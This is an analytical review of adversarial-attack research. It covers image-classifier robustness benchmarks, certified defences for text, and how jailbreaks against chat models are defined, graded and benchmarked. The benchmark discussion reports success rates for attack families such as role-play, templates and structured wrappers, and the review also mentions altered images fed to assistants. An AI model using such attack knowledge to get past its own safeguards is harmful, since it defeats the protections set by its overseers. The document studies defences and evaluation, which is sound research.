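L∞ training clearly did not stop Natural Color Fool, which recolours each part of a picture separately. SemanticAdv, Hosseini and Poovendran's method, succeeded 14% of the time, far less often than on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. L∞ training may have helped, but the two tests used different images and networks, and *SCOOTER* has no undefended network for comparison. Participants also rated only how modified a picture looked, not what it showed. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded by changing a picture's subject, particularly ACA, which produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

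*SCOOTER* describes success and subtlety as uncorrelated, but its own figures suggest a trade-off. Among the six attacks, the more successful ones tended to produce pictures that looked more modified, with a rank correlation of 0.83, though six attacks are too few to confirm the pattern.

Automatic measures of image quality did not help find the subtle attacks. When *SCOOTER* combined eight such measures into one score, Natural Color Fool scored best, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered. For now, a researcher who gives up the norm bound and still wants to call an attack subtle has to ask people, which costs about £215 per attack.

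## Can a defence hold against attack types it was not built for?

Researchers can find out whether a defence copes with new kinds of attack by training a model on some types of attack and testing it on types left out of training. They don't need a contest like bird-or-bicycle for this.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced the term "unforeseen attack" for a type that the defence's designer did not know about. Their test, ImageNet-UA, is for models that may have trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. It measures them on six others:

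- L1 changes a few pixel values by a lot.
- Elastic warps the image smoothly, much like the attack of Xiao and colleagues.
- JPEG changes the numbers that a compressed image file stores for each small patch, instead of the pixel values.
- Fog lays artificial fog over the picture and adjusts its pattern.
- Snow adds flakes in random places and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor covers the picture with striped noise and adjusts the stripes.

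All six attacks use the model's gradients to choose the most harmful settings. Random fog or snow did little damage. Optimization made the snowflakes fainter, yet they caused more errors than heavy random snow.

### Matching the sizes of different attacks

A warp and a layer of fog have no common unit of size, and a poor choice of size can mislead. One L2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warps when they were small but failed when they were large. Kang and colleagues therefore matched the attacks by how hard they are to defend against:

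1. For each attack, train networks on that attack at many sizes, and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches at each test size.
2. Start the range at the largest size that such a network handles about as well as clean images. End it where accuracy drops below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people.
3. From that range, pick the six sizes whose accuracies come closest to those for L∞, which run from 84.6% down to 12.9%.

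A model's score against attack A is then

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from step 1)

For elastic warps the best accuracies add up to about 402, so a model whose accuracies add up to 201 scores 50. A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained on that attack.

The table gives results on ImageNet-100. Budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

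| Trained on | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

As the L∞ training budget rose from 4 to 32, the L∞ score rose by 16 points and the mean score on unforeseen attacks fell by more than 10. Anyone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked the network that did worse on unforeseen ones. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the fall, because the L2 network with a budget of 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy and still scores 50.5. But the mean hardly moved between 4 and 8, and fell only above 8, which is the largest budget in common use for photographs.

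L2 training helped against every unforeseen attack except fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Both scores are about half of what training directly on each attack can achieve.

Some methods raised scores without using attacks in training. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised an ordinary network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy. Training on about a billion images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0.

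### Nineteen attacks on the full ImageNet

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the test in a rewritten version of the same paper. They supplied 19 attacks, and the main score is now the average accuracy against eight of them at a medium size. Four of the eight, elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor, come from the earlier version. Of the others, wood overlays rings like wood grain, glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bands, kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and pixel makes parts of the picture blocky.

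People still labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch did the most harm, at 80.2%.

Gradient search was more effective than random search for these attacks, the opposite of the result for rotations. Average accuracy was 7.2% under gradient search and 74.1% under random search with a thousand tries per image. The difference from rotations is probably because these attacks adjust many numbers instead of three.

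The table shows seven of the models. ConvNeXt and ViT are newer network designs than ResNet-50.

| Model | Clean | L∞ 4/255 | Mean of eight | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
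| ConvNeXt, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| ViT, L∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline because, on ResNet-50, it averaged 13.9% across eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%, so L2 would have had no advantage if JPEG had been left out.

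DINOv2 has the best average without any adversarial training, but its figures are doubtful. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with attacks from AutoAttack, its L∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero and stayed there even with half the budget. The eight unforeseen attacks also rely on PGD, so they may overstate its accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, another way of altering training images, raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4%. A network trained on a union of norms by a method called Meta Noise Generation reached 51.1%. The paper's text compares this with 21.4% for an L2-trained network, but the gain is much smaller over two other networks in its tables, an L∞-trained one at 39.8% and a different L2-trained one at 45.8%. With 50 million generated training images, L∞ training alone reached 51.5%, so extra data helped about as much as extra attack types.

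### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

Instead of listing more attacks, a designer could train on every change that leaves a picture looking the same. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They measured similarity with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which works as follows:

1. Run both pictures through an image network and record the output of every layer.
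2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of values to length 1. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
3. Join everything into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the L2 distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

A norm still does the measuring, but it compares what the network detects in the two pictures instead of their pixels.

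To test whether the distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants an original and an attacked picture for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers across seven attacks at three strengths. With AlexNet as the measuring network, the average distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even an untrained network gave a stronger correlation than L2. These correlations use averages for whole attacks, so the distance may be less reliable for a single picture.

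Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm ball of ordinary adversarial training with the set of pictures x′ whose distance d(x, x′) is at most ε. Finding the worst picture in this set is harder than in a norm ball, because no simple clipping step brings a picture back inside the limit. The strongest attack, LPA, subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the distance exceeds ε, and adjusts the penalty's weight until it finds a picture within the limit. Training uses a faster version of LPA.

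On ImageNet-100, people notice all the test attacks about equally often at the sizes used. "All five" means the attacker may pick the best of the five attacks for each image. In the last row, the network being trained also measures the distance.

| Trained on | Clean | All five | LPA | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
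| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Warp | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| Recolour | 90.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy against all five attacks without using any of them. The gain over L2 training came from warps and recolouring, since the L2-trained network did slightly better on the other three. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network reached 27.8% against four attacks. A network trained on all four reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train, though its clean accuracy was much higher (84.0% versus 71.6%).

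It is debatable whether those attacks were unforeseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest one tested and already contains a large portion of the others. The data support them, because LPA also succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 or warp attack did. This overlap helps defenders, because one type of training covers several attacks, but it makes the result much weaker evidence that protection extends beyond the region used in training.

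In a harder test by Kaufmann and colleagues, a perceptually trained network averaged 26.2% accuracy across eight attacks on ImageNet-100. They give 22.6% for the best norm-trained network in their text, but their table includes an L2-trained one at 25.0%, so the lead is about one point.

The learned distance is also a neural network, and neural networks can be fooled. LPA cut the accuracy of the best perceptually trained networks to 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. The classifier failed inside the allowed region in both cases, so these results do not show that the distance was wrong. To fool the distance itself, an attacker would need an image that looks plainly different from the original but has a small learned distance from it.

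The study with participants is somewhat reassuring, because it included pictures that LPA had made and the distance still matched people's answers. But LPA only searches for pictures that fool the classifier. Searching directly for the most visible change that the distance misses would be a much tougher test. Another problem with the version in the table is that its measuring network changes throughout training, so the set of allowed pictures changes too.

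### When to expect protection to carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal looked for a condition under which robustness should generalize. They call an attacker unforeseen when the changes available to it include all those used in training and more. By this definition, an L2 attacker with twice the perturbation budget used in training is unforeseen, even though the type of attack is the same.

They divide a model into a part h that extracts features and a part that turns the features into a label. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

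V(h, N) = Eₓ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Their theorem limits how much worse the model can do against the unforeseen attacker:

loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final classifier can change. If ρσ is 2 and the features move by at most 0.3, the loss can rise by at most 0.6. An attacker who can move the features only slightly therefore has little power to change the answer.

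The designer doesn't know T, though, so cannot compute V(h, T). The theory therefore needs an "expansion function", which gives an upper limit on any model's variation over T based on its variation over S. If one exists, reducing variation over the known attacks also lowers the limit for the unknown ones. An expansion function does not always exist. For example, if S contains only the original image, every model has zero variation over S, so we can't use that value to infer how a model responds to any attack.

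Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that a suitable rule exists for linear feature extractors and norm balls, under a condition on the weights. For deep networks they had only measurements. In 315 saved networks for each training norm, variation over the larger set stayed below a straight line with a fairly gentle slope. Those measurements covered only L∞ and L2, so they don't establish such a rule for warps or fog.

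The practical result is variation regularization, which adds the variation over S to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. "All" combines the training attack with larger L∞ and L2 changes, warps and recolouring.

| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Training attack or warp | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
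| L2, 0.5 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, 8/255 | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

Neither network was trained on warped images, so the improvement from 0.8% to 34.4% is striking. Still, an attacker who can use every attack type succeeds on nearly nine images in ten, and the L∞-trained network lost ten points of clean accuracy. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against the union of four other attacks rose by only one point. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that their bound can be too loose to predict the loss well.

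### A benchmark of 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. The types were attacks bounded by each of the three norms, warps, elastic warps, recolouring, two forms of JPEG attack and attacks within an LPIPS limit. As in ImageNet-UA, the score compares each defence with a network trained directly on the attack, and a score of 100 means the two are equally accurate.

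The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on three norms with extra data. A network trained on L2 alone with a million synthetic images scored 65.44. When each defence was scored only on its worst attack, the best score was 3.30, from perceptual training with the variation penalty. Every defence did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

The worst-case score is harsh, because one bad result out of 180 determines it. But the comparison network was tested against the same attack at the same strength and was about 30 times as accurate as the best defence, so a designer who knew the attack in advance could have provided some protection.

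Elastic warps were among the hardest attacks, and no defence scored above 38.48 on average across their 20 strengths. Longer perceptual training raised the average score over all attacks but lowered the worst-case score because of elastic warps. Larger networks, which usually help against a single norm, generally did worse here than smaller ones.

### Learning new attacks as they appear

Such results suggest that defenders cannot realistically prepare for every attack in advance. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead ask how quickly a defender can recover. In their scenario, the defender deploys a model, someone publishes a new attack, and the defender has a grace period to update the model. During that period, the model may be less robust than usual, but its robustness must not collapse.

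Updating takes 10 passes through the training images, compared with 100 for the original training. A model fine-tuned on the new attack may lose its resistance to the old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues proved that the gap in loss between any two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each can move the model's scores, plus a term for sampling error. Unlike the 2022 theorem, theirs does not require either attack to contain the other. They therefore penalize how far attacks move the scores, both in the original training and in each update. Accuracy against the union of L2, warps and recolouring was 5.48 points higher with the penalty than with the same procedure without it.

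Other recent work tests defences on unseen attacks that are much closer to the training attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it. Its strongest version, fine-tuned on L∞ attacks, kept 70.18% accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, against L2 changes of up to 1. The paper's unseen attacks are L1 and L2, so this high figure does not show how the defence would handle warps or fog. Defences of this kind also often add random steps, which can make attacks an unreliable test of robustness, so *MultiRobustBench* excludes models with such steps.

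*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests on three norms and common corruptions. It notes that, for networks trained from scratch, resistance to artificial corruptions only weakly predicts resistance to natural changes in the data. These studies hold out different attacks, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other.

### Does transfer put two attacks in one class?

Training on one attack can protect against another without the two exploiting the same weakness, and this protection often runs in only one direction. In the table from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a model trained on L2 attacks gets 56.6% accuracy against JPEG attacks, while one trained on JPEG attacks gets 1.8% against L2 attacks. The L2 ball may simply contain most of the harmful JPEG changes. One-way transfer can happen because one set of changes is larger than the other, even if the attacks have little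 else in common.

A defence's failure to transfer between two attacks is also weak evidence that they differ in kind, because by that standard every perturbation budget would need its own class. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one budget generalizes poorly to others. Training at a small budget fails against stronger attacks, and training at a large budget loses some accuracy against weaker ones.

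The training method also affects how much robustness carries over to warps. Under the same attacks, none carried over with ordinary L2 training, but a good deal did with the variation penalty.

A defence can also weaken two attacks at once by making the network more robust in general. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AugMix raised the scores against L1, elastic warps, fog, snow and Gabor noise, although the network had trained on none of them. The JPEG score stayed at 1.8. The five attacks AugMix helped against look nothing alike, so it probably made the network less fragile overall.

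Checking whether two attacks fool the same images is more informative. Laidlaw and colleagues found only partial overlap between the images vulnerable to L2 attacks and those vulnerable to warps. The clearest separation in their data is between warps and recolouring. Training on warps gave 2.9% accuracy against recolouring, and training on recolouring gave 0.0% against warps, at attack sizes that people notice about equally often. Both results come from one network design and ordinary adversarial training, which also made L2 attacks and warps look unrelated.

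## What marks out an attack class when the input is text?

A pixel value can change by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but a letter either changes or stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so researchers attacking text classifiers needed another way to define a small change.

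### Counting edits

The closest substitute for a norm is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words that turn one text into another. The phrase "flights from New York to Florida" comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

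| Changed version | Same meaning? | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| flihts from New York to Florida | yes | 1 |
| no flights from New York to Florida | no | 1 |
| flights to Florida from New York | yes | 4 |
| flights from Florida to New York | no | 4 |

A limit of three edits excludes the paraphrase in the third row. A limit of four includes it, but also includes the version with flights in the wrong direction. Tramèr and colleagues showed that image norms have the same problem. How much it matters depends on the task. A program that sorts messages by topic should treat all four versions alike, but one that books tickets should not.

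Robustness can be certified under edit distance. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) adapted the Lipschitz method to characters. They bounded how much one character edit can change the gap between the top two scores, then divided the gap by that bound and rounded down to get the certified number of edits. On a news topic classification dataset, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

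Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certify word edits with a form of randomized smoothing, extending a method from *RS-Del* (2023). They delete each word with a high probability p, classify thousands of the resulting fragments and take the most common label. If an attacker edits r words, all of the edited words disappear from a share pʳ of the fragments, and those fragments look just as they would have without the attack. The label is therefore safe as long as

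pʳ ≥ 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 98% to 2%, the right-hand side is 0.52. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the certificate covers six edits. Even a unanimous vote could not extend it to seven.

The median certificate covered 2 words for news items averaging 38 words, 2 for film reviews averaging 231, and 8 for news articles averaging 385. Some other certificates, such as those of the earlier method RanMASK, cover only replaced words, so they don't apply if an attacker inserts even one word. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy on the film reviews by about five points, more than on most of the other data. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because one word, such as "not", can reverse a review. If one word can do that, a certificate for even one edit can guarantee the wrong label, as the MNIST certificates did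 for redrawn digits.

### Measuring meaning

Another approach compares meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. The attacker may then make any change that keeps the similarity to the original above a threshold.

Simple versions of this ignore word order. The original phrase, its paraphrase and the reversed flights contain the same six words, so a measure that averages their word embeddings finds zero distance between any two of them. Models that process whole sentences can do better, but in 2019 leading models trained on existing paraphrase data scored below 40% accuracy on PAWS. Adding PAWS examples to their training data raised their accuracy to 85%.

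Thresholds also need checking against people's judgement. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. In one film review, it had changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had reported that people's labels for original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a review can remain positive or negative after its details have turned to nonsense.

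Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its apparent strength had come from loose limits. These also explained why it had seemed to beat an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, whose search method was better when both attacks were tested under the same limits.

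An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

### Limiting the added text

For chat models, some researchers limit only what an attacker may add. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers a harmful prompt P followed by any string α of at most l tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads:

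{ P + α : |α| ≤ l }

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, far too many to check. The paper's defence, erase-and-check, instead deletes one token from the end of the incoming prompt, then two, and so on up to a maximum, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than that maximum, one version is the original harmful prompt. The guarantee is then as good as the filter's ability to recognize undisguised harmful prompts.

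A certificate of this kind must hold for every length up to the limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. This defence removes any two-token addition but fails against a one-token addition, because it also deletes part of the request.

This limit excludes the paraphrase, whatever length it allows, because "flights to Florida from New York" is not the original phrase with something added. The same gap matters for chat models, where *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) finds that erase-and-check gives no guarantee against attacks that work through the meaning of the whole prompt rather than through a removable ending.

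### From a wrong label to a prohibited answer

Chat models changed the attacker's goal as well as the input, and two 2026 papers define attacks on them without mentioning a distance. *AISA* (2026) defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that gets a model to produce harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes attackers by what they want and how much access they have to the model.

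Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the distance disappeared. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. The norm ball was there to keep the right answer fixed while the attacker changed the pixels. A prohibited answer is prohibited whatever the user typed. The two requirements look like this:

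- Image classifier: for every x′ in the ball around x, the model gives the label that people gave x.
- Chat model: for every possible prompt, the model's answer lies outside the set H of prohibited answers.

The second requirement doesn't tie the input to an original x, so an attacker may write anything, much as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. The difficulty is instead in defining H, which nobody has done formally. Even an obvious definition includes trivial cases, such as a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

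### The case that the problems became harder

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr from the earlier work on images, argue that in research on attacks it has become harder to define the problem, solve it and evaluate the results. The 2026 conference version of their paper has a blunter title, which says the field "is not making any progress" on language models.

Their argument about solving the problem is about how attacks are found. Against an image classifier, PGD follows the gradient of a well-defined loss, and automated attacks find stronger adversarial examples than people do. Text is discrete and harmfulness has no well-defined loss, so researchers optimize proxies, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Human experts often still find the strongest attacks on chat models. This also weakens defences, because adversarial training depends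 on strong automated attacks.

Evaluation is difficult because many leading models are closed and change without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later. A defence can also look perfect by refusing every request, and no single test measures how useful a general-purpose model remains.

In another 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues also blame the field's priorities, arguing that researchers value record attack results against proprietary models over comparable work on open ones. They call for simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. They also object that current tests fail to separate alignment from robustness. If a chat model gives a harmful answer under attack, the attack may have defeated its safeguards, or the model may never have learned to refuse that request. Image benchmarks avoid this confusion by reporting clean accuracy separately.

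Among the objections Rando and colleagues raise to their own view is that preventing jailbreaks could be simpler than classifying images robustly. A classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chat model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a prohibited request into questions that each look harmless, so it remains hard to establish that a model will never reveal the information.

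### Who grades the answers?

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Rando and colleagues, but evaluations from 2026 address many of the same difficulties. The most complete is from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known attacks. The plain requests produced unsafe answers 11.08% of the time and the disguised ones 18.65%. This partly addresses the complaint about entanglement, because the 7.57-point difference measures the effect of the attacks separately from the models' ordinary failures.

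The benchmark sorts attacks by how they work instead of how far they move an input. Its scheme has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each attack belongs only to the mechanism that dominates it. Averaged over the models, the rates of unsafe answers were:

| Category of attack | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (requests placed inside a structured format) | 32.8% |
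| Encoding, direct override and both perturbation categories | 12.0% to 14.9% |

The perturbation categories, which most closely resemble norm-bounded attacks, were barely more effective than plain requests. The ranking is tentative because the benchmark used only one or a few attacks per category, and a model may give a harmless answer to an encoded request only because it cannot decode the request. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

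All these figures depend on an automated grader. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the grader would then report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, about twice the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues found. The labelled responses were probably harder to grade than most, so the error in the published rates is unknown.

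Graders also disagree with each other. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested several graders on the same responses. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, and a classifier built for the task caught 97%. Adding innocuous framing around a harmful answer, without altering the answer, changed the chat models' ratings 57% to 100% of the time. The grader, like the learned image distance LPIPS, is a neural network that can be fooled.

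*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from Schwinn's group, compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This overstates how poorly the graders perform in general, because the study used only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to grade. People judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%, although the paper gives the figure as 78%.

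False alarms favour attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, an attacker who collects 10,000 safe answers is almost certain to get at least one flagged. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Researchers disagree on what a grader should count as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because one study counts any answer that is not a refusal, another counts any serious attempt to respond, and a third counts only answers that fulfil the harmful request. The choice of criterion can change a result as much as the choice of perturbation budget does for images.

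### What a measurable limit costs

Norm limits gave researchers a clear score, but critics say they made the research less relevant. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that researchers could have invented similar toy problems for chat models, such as attacks limited to a few changed words, but mostly chose to study realistic attackers instead. The MLCommons results support that choice, because a benchmark that allowed only small perturbations would have missed the role-play attacks, which succeeded more than twice as often.

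Rando and colleagues answer that a paper should state whether it studies a real security risk or tries to advance scientific understanding. An imprecise demonstration can be enough to show a risk, but advancing understanding requires formal sub-problems on which progress can be measured. This division is reasonable but has limits. Erase-and-check addresses a well-defined problem with a sound guarantee, yet neither helps against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. Removing limits on the attacker also has a drawback, since a success rate of 35.7% covers only the attacks that somebody tried and is little guide to the worst prompt a person could write.

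### Pictures given to chat models

Norm budgets still apply when chat models also accept images. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so attackers can use gradients again, and they have a photograph to start from. The 2026 comparison of four attacks on vision-language models gave each attack an L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps, four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet.

Whether the budget is meaningful depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants the model to misdescribe a photograph, the budget still keeps the true description the same. If the goal is a prohibited answer, the argument of Rando and colleagues applies to pictures as well, because users who attack a chatbot directly can upload any image, including pure static. A limit on visible change is more realistic when the attacker has to keep someone else from noticing the change, such as a user whose assistant reads the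 altered photograph.

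## Are the attack classes found in nature or drawn by researchers?

MLCommons sorts attacks on chat models by how they work. RobustBench sorts attacks on image classifiers by norm, and Gilmer and colleagues sort them by what the attacker is free to submit. Each scheme suits the people who use it, but its usefulness is not evidence that its classes exist in nature.

Here, a division between attacks counts as natural if it matches a difference in how models fail that exists regardless of what anyone calls it. Because people build and train the models, such a difference can exist in one network but not in another.

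### Three claims about convention

Someone who calls the attack classes arbitrary may mean any of three things:

- The budget is a convention. Nothing special happens to a network at 8/255 that does not happen at 7/255.
- The choice of norm is a convention. Researchers picked L∞ and L2, and could have measured changes in another way.
- The difference between two types of attack is a convention. L∞ noise and rotations, say, expose the same weakness under two names.

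The field's history almost entirely supports the claim about budgets. Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 8/255, and many other values would have worked just as well.

Engstrom and colleagues describe using a norm to measure similarity as a convention, which researchers adopted because a rigorous definition of visual similarity would require a formal account of human perception. Still, some norms suit particular situations, as L0 does for spam.

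Neither claim implies the third. A law that sets adulthood at 18 draws an arbitrary line, yet children and adults differ. Similarly, two types of attack can really differ even if the budget used to separate them is arbitrary.

The evidence for differences between attack classes varies from pair to pair. L1 and L∞ attacks, for example, differ mainly on models trained against L∞ attacks. Anyone can measure that difference, but it exists because a defender chose that training.

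### Five tests for a real class

Five kinds of evidence could show that two attacks belong together, and all of them can mislead.

1. Shared cause: both attacks exploit the same flaw in the model. This comes closest to what "natural" means, but the answer depends on how finely one describes the flaw. "The network relies on cues that people ignore" covers nearly every attack on image classifiers, while "this one filter has too large a weight" covers almost none.
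2. Shared cure: one change to the model removes both weaknesses. A general improvement, such as AugMix, can do this for unrelated weaknesses, much as aspirin relieves both headaches and fevers.
3. Transfer of protection: training against one attack also protects against the other. This can happen merely because one set of changes contains most of the other. It also depends on how the defender trains the model, as the variation penalty showed, so a boundary defined by transfer can move while the attacks stay the same.
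4. Shared search method: the same algorithm finds both. Gradient search would put smooth warps in a class with pixel noise and leave out rotations, but probably only because a rotation has so few settings. That is a fact about the attack, not about the network's weakness.
5. An edge that is not arbitrary: the model's behaviour changes sharply at a point that nobody chose. The lack of one proves little, since day differs from night despite dusk. A sharp edge can also be irrelevant. Every altered image has either an odd or an even number of changed pixels, and no known failure depends on which.

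Agreement between several of these tests would be much better evidence than any one of them.

### Classes of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input supplied by an adversary, whatever the input's own properties. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term while co-writing Szegedy and colleagues' paper, prefers the same definition. He stresses that it does not require a small change, and notes that researchers have never agreed on a standard definition.

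The definition applies well beyond neural networks. Camouflage and disguises fool people, and a carefully built input can fool a hand-coded classifier. Gilmer and colleagues treat the subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once somebody optimizes for it. Their five levels of attacker freedom reflect real differences between attackers' situations, because a spammer can choose any picture and a film pirate cannot. But the levels may not correspond to the flaws being exploited, since inputs at one level may exploit unrelated flaws or share a flaw with inputs at another level.

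NIST's taxonomy takes a similar approach. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks along five lines:

- whether the system makes predictions or generates content
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens
- the property that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge

The index of attack types has entries for "evasion" and "black-box evasion" but none for L∞, L2 or rotations. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

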